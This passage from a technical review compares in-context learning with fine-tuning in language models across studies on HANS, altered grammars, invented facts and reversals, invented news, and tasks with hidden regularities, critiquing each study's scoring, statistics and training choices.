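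A model that had learned the original rules perfectly would therefore treat 132 as an error. Even in the nearest language, shorter strings contain 132 two or three times on average, and the model has to detect one further error among these occurrences. Poor performance on the more distant languages does not show that a model learned the original one badly.

Both methods fail on the more distant languages, so their ties there provide as little evidence about generalization as those between small OPT models on HANS. The nearest language is the only one on which both methods have a chance to succeed, so the finding that they are equal out of domain depends mostly on that language.

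Three runs per method are also few for showing that the two methods perform equally well. If both methods' scores vary equally between runs, their averages must differ by about 2.3 standard deviations to be significant in a t-test, compared with 0.9 with ten runs each.

Despite the equal scores, Ghosh and colleagues recommend in-context learning for languages unlike the examples. They argue that it preserves the model's general knowledge of language because it leaves the weights unchanged. That may be a good reason to choose it when one model has to serve many purposes, but these experiments did not measure whether that knowledge is preserved.

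### Was the 2023 score unfair?

Ghosh and colleagues say that Mosbach and colleagues only partly met the conditions on task and resources, and failed the condition on scoring because they used a measure that is not comparable across methods.

This criticism is right about raw loss. A prompted model and a fine-tuned one process different inputs with different weights, so a lower loss under one method does not show that the model has learned more. Mosbach and colleagues instead used a rule that compares the probabilities of the two label words, which come from the same input and the same weights. Anything about a method that raises or lowers both probabilities by the same factor does not affect the answer. Ghosh and colleagues defend their own test with the same argument. On MNLI, their test is nearly the same as this rule, because a model passes if it gives the correct label a lower loss than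 an incorrect one.

A narrower objection would be stronger. Accuracy suffers when a model leans towards one label word, even if it can tell the two kinds of pairs apart. Define

d(x) = log p(Yes | x) − log p(No | x),

and suppose that d is 2.0 and 1.6 for two entailed pairs and 1.1 and 0.7 for two non-entailed ones. The model answers Yes to all four, which gives an accuracy of 50%. Yet both entailed pairs have higher values than both non-entailed ones, so the AUC is 1.

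Many of the prompted OPT models scored about 50% on HANS. Calculating the AUC from the same probabilities would show whether these models had learned nothing or could tell the two classes apart but strongly preferred one word. Accuracy remains a reasonable measure of how well each method works as it stands, because users would have to correct that preference before they could use this ability.

### New genres in MNLI

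Ghosh and colleagues also ran both methods on MNLI, with all three labels and an instruction that explained them. They counted test sentence pairs from the same genre as the examples as in-distribution, and pairs from another genre as out-of-distribution. With more examples, fine-tuning did better than in-context learning on both.

They see a contradiction with their results on changed grammars, and blame natural-language datasets for blurring the line between familiar and unfamiliar data. But the tests changed different things:

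| Test | What changes | Correct answer for a given input | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, new genre | the source of the text | stays the same | fine-tuning ahead |
| HANS | the inputs, so that a shortcut fails | stays the same | equal in OPT-30B, fine-tuning ahead in medium-sized models |
| Changed grammar | the rules | can change | about equal, poor beyond the nearest language |

A new genre is the mildest of these changes. The task and the labels are the same, and a shortcut that works in travel guides probably works in fiction too, so it is unsurprising that a method that leads in one genre also leads in another. Every pair still comes from MNLI, so this was not an out-of-domain test if that means using a different dataset for the same task.

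The MNLI results are therefore consistent with those on HANS. They suggest that fine-tuning can keep its in-domain advantage through an ordinary change of topic and style, which neither HANS nor an altered grammar tests.

### Limits of the grammar experiments

Ghosh and colleagues' grammars leave out the problem that made HANS important, which is that many training examples fit both the correct rule and a shortcut. Their experiments therefore provide little evidence about which method is more likely to adopt a shortcut. A grammar would be a good tool for studying this, since a researcher could control exactly how many examples contradict the shortcut.

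All the languages in the study are context-free, and the researchers note that other classes of language may give different results. The strings also have no meaning, which helps to isolate how models learn patterns. But deciding whether one sentence entails another depends on more than patterns.

Fine-tuning used a fixed learning rate for each model family, from 0.000005 for OPT, Mistral and Llama-2 to 0.00005 for Qwen, Gemma and Llama-3. The researchers chose the best epoch but did not search for better rates. Better tuning could only have increased fine-tuning's lead on the original language. The effect on the altered languages is harder to predict, because a model that fits the original rules more closely might perform worse on new ones.

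The study also covers only full fine-tuning and models without instruction tuning. Ghosh and colleagues left out instruction-tuned models because their task has no instructions, although most people prompt instruction-tuned models in practice. None of the 18 models has more than 13 billion parameters. Ghosh and colleagues expect larger ones to improve under both methods, with fine-tuning still ahead on the trained language. Results on unfamiliar data are harder to predict, because prompted OPT models caught up with fine-tuned ones on HANS only at 30 billion parameters.

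## Same-model tests in which in-context learning generalizes further

In-context learning generalized further than fine-tuning in several other studies that used the same model for both methods. Most of them gave the model new facts, through fine-tuning or in the prompt, and then tested it on statements that follow from those facts but do not appear among them, rather than on labelling unfamiliar inputs.

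Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues ran a wide range of such tests in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and invented the facts so that the model could not have learned them in pretraining.

### One fact in reverse

One of the invented facts is "femp are more dangerous than glon". The training data contain 100 comparisons of this kind, each repeated ten times after different opening phrases such as "Did you know that". The test compares the probabilities of two statements:

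- glon are less dangerous than femp
- glon are more dangerous than femp

The first follows from the fact and the second contradicts it, so guessing would get 50% right.

Fine-tuning raises the probability of each next word in the training sentences. Training on "femp are more dangerous than glon" makes "glon" more likely after "femp are more dangerous than", but it does not train the model to continue "glon are". In-context learning keeps the original fact in the prompt, where the model can use it directly when it processes the reversed statement. In-context learning did modestly better on these reversals.

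In-context learning's lead was much larger on an existing dataset of fictional celebrities, with 3,600 training examples. For some celebrities, the name always came before the description, such as "Daphne Barrington" before "the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". For others, the training data had both orders. In the test, the model had to match a description from the first group to one of four names. It got nearly every answer right with the whole dataset in the prompt but almost none after fine-tuning, far worse than the 25% expected from guessing.

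A score near zero means the model was biased as well as unable to reverse the fact. It always preferred names that had followed a description during training, which the correct names never had. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen, 2026) reduced this bias in a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, by also training it to produce random names from the dataset, then let it answer freely instead of choosing from a list. The fine-tuned model still failed, even with 16 attempts per question, so the bias cannot fully explain the failure.

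The invented vocabulary may have made in-context learning less effective. When Lampinen and colleagues replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense words, the prompted model's score fell considerably. They suspect that a model uses a long prompt less well when it is full of unfamiliar words, which would also explain in-context learning's smaller lead on femp and glon.

### Syllogisms and categories

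Syllogisms require a model to combine two statements. From "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", it follows that all troff are yomp. There were 69 training examples, and the test had six possible statements about each pair of terms, so guessing would get about 17% right. The fine-tuned model did better than guessing, but the prompted model did much better. Fine-tuning may have succeeded mainly where simple word associations lead to the right answer. Such associations would also suggest a link between troff and yomp if "some" replaced "all" in both statements, although no such conclusion would follow.

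The largest test used 110 categories of animals and objects, with realistic properties and relations but nonsense names. Lampinen and colleagues spread the facts over 2,200 short articles and tested four kinds of statement:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Trained facts in other words | in-context learning somewhat better |
| Reversed facts | in-context learning clearly better, fine-tuning above chance |
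| Syllogisms | in-context learning clearly better |
| Categories with only one trained fact, their parent category | hard for both, little difference |

Fine-tuned models could sometimes handle reversals here, probably because they could also use related facts to reach the answer. For example, a model that learns "birds include eagles" might have to judge whether eagles are a type of bird. If it also learned that eagles have wings, it has another reason to connect eagles with birds, whereas the celebrity data include no such related facts.

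The two methods used the same model but not always the same amount of data. For the largest datasets, the researchers put only an eighth of the documents in the prompt, because longer prompts caused interference. This left out some information but also gave the model less text to search. The documents overlap, so the effect on the comparison is unclear. The error bars for the category tests show variation between types of inference, not between training runs.

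In the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, in-context learning did worse than fine-tuning on some of the category tests, including syllogisms. In-context learning's advantage in using facts therefore also seems to require a capable enough model.

### Training on inferences made in context

Lampinen and colleagues also used in-context learning to improve fine-tuning. They prompted a model with the training data, had it write inferences from the data, and added these to the training set. In the local version, the model works on one sentence at a time and could turn "femp are more dangerous than glon" into "glon are less dangerous than femp". In the global version, the model has the whole training set in its prompt and links one document to the others.

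With these additions, fine-tuning did about as well as in-context learning on the celebrity reversals and often better on the category tests. The method takes more computation before and during training, but the model can then answer without a long prompt.

The improved scores do not mean that fine-tuning taught the model to draw inferences itself. In the femp example, the added inference is the test statement, so the model only has to remember it. Chaudhry and colleagues tested how far the benefit extends by teaching Gemini 2.5 Flash two separate category structures, with 7,140 documents each, and adding inferences for only one. The model did no better on the other structure than after ordinary fine-tuning. They attribute the improvement on reversals in the first structure to exact copies of test questions in the added data.

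Training the model to reason before it answers worked better. The model first learned from a few worked examples, then practised on 974 questions, with rewards for correct answers. All the practice questions were about the first structure, but the model also improved on the second. It came close to in-context learning on syllogisms in the first structure but remained far behind on reversals that it could not work around.

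One successful answer shows how reasoning can help with a reversal. Asked who had swum with the mythical Kraken, the model recalled celebrities and their descriptions one by one, looking for a match. Each step went from name to description, the direction the model had learned. This approach fails if the model doesn't recall the right name or misremembers a description.

The comparison is no longer equal, because the fine-tuned model received extra practice and worked examples from a teacher model. But it does show that part of the difficulty lies in recalling and combining facts. The facts of the second structure were already in the weights, and the model could use many of them once it had learned to do this.

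### Questions about invented news

In *New News*, a separate group of researchers, Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025), found a similar difference in openly released models. They wrote 75 invented but plausible news items and 375 multiple-choice questions about their consequences, then tested Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. One item defines the "addiplication" of x and y as (x + y) · y, and a question asks for the addiplication of 3 and 4, which is (3 + 4) · 4 = 28.

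Models with at least 3 billion parameters did well when the news was in the prompt but poorly after fine-tuning on it. The two smallest models often failed even with the news in the prompt, so they had little in-context ability to carry over into the weights.

The best remedy was again to train on text that a model had produced in context. The model wrote questions about the news and answered them with the news in its prompt. In mathematics and coding, fine-tuning the larger models on these questions and answers nearly matched in-context learning. As with the added inferences, some of the generated questions may closely resemble the test questions.

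The arrangement of the training text turned out to be very important. When the news came before the practice questions in the same text, the model learned almost nothing from them. Park and colleagues explain that the answer is then too easy to predict. For a target word with probability p, the loss is −log p, and its derivative with respect to the word's score z before normalization is

∂(−log p)/∂z = p − 1.

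If the model gives the right answer a probability of 10% without the news, the derivative is −0.9. If the probability is 98% with the news in context, the derivative is −0.02, so the training signal is 45 times weaker. Lampinen and colleagues suspect that a similar effect explains why augmented data worked better when they split documents into single sentences.

### Problems with a hidden regularity

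In-context learning has also done better on some tasks that involve solving problems instead of using facts. Yin, He and colleagues (2024), in *Deeper Insights Without Updates*, designed four tasks in which a hidden regularity makes the answer easier to find. One is arithmetic:

(2 + 3) + (−1 − 4 + 5) · (10 + 6 + 2 − 8) = 5

The second bracket is zero in every example, so a model that notices this can ignore the third. The researchers tested seven models with 0.5 to about 7 billion parameters. Fine-tuning used 1,600 examples, and prompts had up to 32. The table gives the average accuracy of the seven models, in percent:

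| Task | Hidden regularity | No examples | Fine-tuned | Prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | one factor is always zero | 27.3 | 74.7 | 59.3 |
| Code reading | some functions do not affect the output | 37.0 | 48.9 | 62.6 |
| Connections between cities | most of the links are irrelevant | 36.3 | 48.5 | 66.3 |
| Logical formulas | one part settles the answer | 58.5 | 56.5 | 68.4 |

Prompting did better than fine-tuning in all seven models on the last three tasks. On arithmetic, fine-tuning led by 21 to 40 points in four of the seven, including Yi-6B. Yin and colleagues describe this lead as slight and limited to Qwen models, which does not match their scores.

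Some of the fine-tuning seems to have hardly worked. It lowered average accuracy on logical formulas, with Qwen1.5-7B falling from 71.9% to 41.7%. The answers for both logical formulas and city connections are always True or False, so random guessing would score about 50%. On city connections, Qwen1.5-1.8B scored only 20.1% without examples and 21.3% after fine-tuning. It must often have written neither word or strongly favored the wrong one. Training on 1,600 correctly formatted answers should at least have taught it to write True or False.

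The same model also took tests with different kinds of problems from those in its examples, such as longer expressions with larger numbers:

| Task | Fine-tuned, familiar | Fine-tuned, unfamiliar | Prompted, familiar | Prompted, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 89.9 | 32.1 | 63.4 | 34.5 |
| Code reading | 53.7 | 34.2 | 58.2 | 44.2 |
| Connections | 21.3 | 0.1 | 35.6 | 12.3 |
| Logical formulas | 66.3 | 0.1 | 68.1 | 24.7 |

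Prompting scored higher than fine-tuning on all four kinds of unfamiliar problems. But on two of them, both methods scored far below the 50% expected from guessing, so only the arithmetic and code-reading results provide much evidence about generalization. In the single model tested, prompting led by 2 points on arithmetic and 10 on code reading.

These tasks also differ from HANS in that a model does well by finding a regularity in its examples, whereas relying on one makes it fail on HANS. A further test removes the regularity, which brings it closer to HANS. In the arithmetic example, changing the 5 in the second bracket to 6 makes the bracket equal 1 and the answer 15. Yin and colleagues report that prompted models made better use of the regularity when it was present, without losing their general ability when it was absent.

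To explain the results, the researchers disrupted parts of GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, during the arithmetic task to see which parts mattered most for the answer. Five of the six most important attention heads (the components that pass information between words) were different with demonstrations in the prompt, while only one was different after fine-tuning. The researchers conclude that in-context learning changes the model's method more than fine-tuning does. That may be right, but weak training would also leave mostly the same heads at the top of the ranking. The fine-tuned model's accuracy still rose from 24.3% to 46.6%, so a large gain does not require a large change in the ranking.

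### One pass through the training data

Ghosh and colleagues object that this comparison fine-tuned the models for only one epoch. In their own experiments with invented languages, the median best epoch was 7.5 for Llama-2, 12 for OPT and 37 for Llama-3. One epoch would usually have been too short there, but their tasks and training sets were different. With 1,600 examples in batches of 8, the single epoch in this comparison still took 200 updates, five times as many as in the main OPT comparison.

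Yin and colleagues argue that further training would have helped little. When they fine-tuned Qwen1.5-1.8B, its loss and average accuracy levelled off after about 100 updates. But this curve covers only the first pass through the data, when the learning rate was already falling. The average also combines a gain of more than 60 points on arithmetic with almost no gain on the other three tasks.

Ghosh and colleagues did not rerun the tasks, so their objection weakens the result without overturning it. It is still unclear whether longer training would let fine-tuning match in-context learning.

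The objection applies less to the tests with invented facts. Lampinen and colleagues trained for 200 to 1,000 updates of 8 or 16 examples each, which means at least 23 passes through the syllogisms. But even the longest run would make only about four passes through the celebrity data.

### Labelling inputs and drawing consequences from facts

The studies matched different things and tested different kinds of generalization:

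| Study | Models | Same for both methods | Different | What the test required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosbach and colleagues | OPT, Pythia | 16 labelled examples, scoring | pattern, choice of checkpoint | labelling pairs on which a shortcut fails |
| Ghosh and colleagues | 18 models up to 13B | example strings, scoring | number of candidate settings | recognizing valid strings after a rule change |
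| Lampinen and colleagues | Gemini 1.5 Flash | source of the facts, scoring | share of the documents used | drawing consequences from facts |
| Chaudhry and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | facts, test questions | extra practice after fine-tuning | drawing consequences from facts |
| Park and colleagues | Qwen 2.5, 0.5B to 32B | news items, test questions | news in view during the test only when prompted | applying news to new questions |
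| Yin and colleagues | seven models up to about 7B | tasks, test problems | 1,600 examples or at most 32 | finding and using a hidden regularity |

In the HANS experiments, the test uses a different kind of sentence but requires the operation shown in every training example. The larger models have probably already learned most of the grammar.

With invented facts, the training data are a set of statements S, and the test concerns a statement c that follows from S but is not in it. Ordinary fine-tuning minimizes

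−Σ log p(s), summed over all s in S.

This loss can become very small if the model only learns to repeat the statements, and it doesn't directly reward a high probability for c. In psychology, latent learning means acquiring information that is of no use for the current task but may be useful for a later one. *Latent learning* (2025) applies the term to this problem in language models. A prompted model doesn't have to retrieve the facts from its weights, because they are still in its context when it gets the question.

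Fine-tuning can therefore match in-context learning on HANS and still fall behind on reversals. Lampinen and colleagues likewise describe their work as going beyond the input-output tasks of earlier comparisons. Training a model to reason supports this explanation, since it made the same stored facts more useful without further training on them.

The distinction does not explain every result. Lampinen and colleagues also invented a mathematical procedure, similar to taking a derivative, that turns expressions such as 64ˣ into x⁶⁴. The model had to apply it to combinations of expressions absent from its examples. As in few-shot labelling, each example showed the operation itself, yet in-context learning generally did better than fine-tuning with few examples. Fine-tuning improved with more examples, while in-context learning stayed about the same. The researchers call these results preliminary,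 and they fine-tuned on only three sets of examples of each size.

Differences between the models may explain part of this. Gemini 1.5 Flash is much newer than OPT and can handle far longer prompts. The smaller models in several of these studies also gained little or nothing from in-context learning. None of the studies tested one model on both HANS and invented facts, so they cannot separate the effect of the task from the effect of the model.
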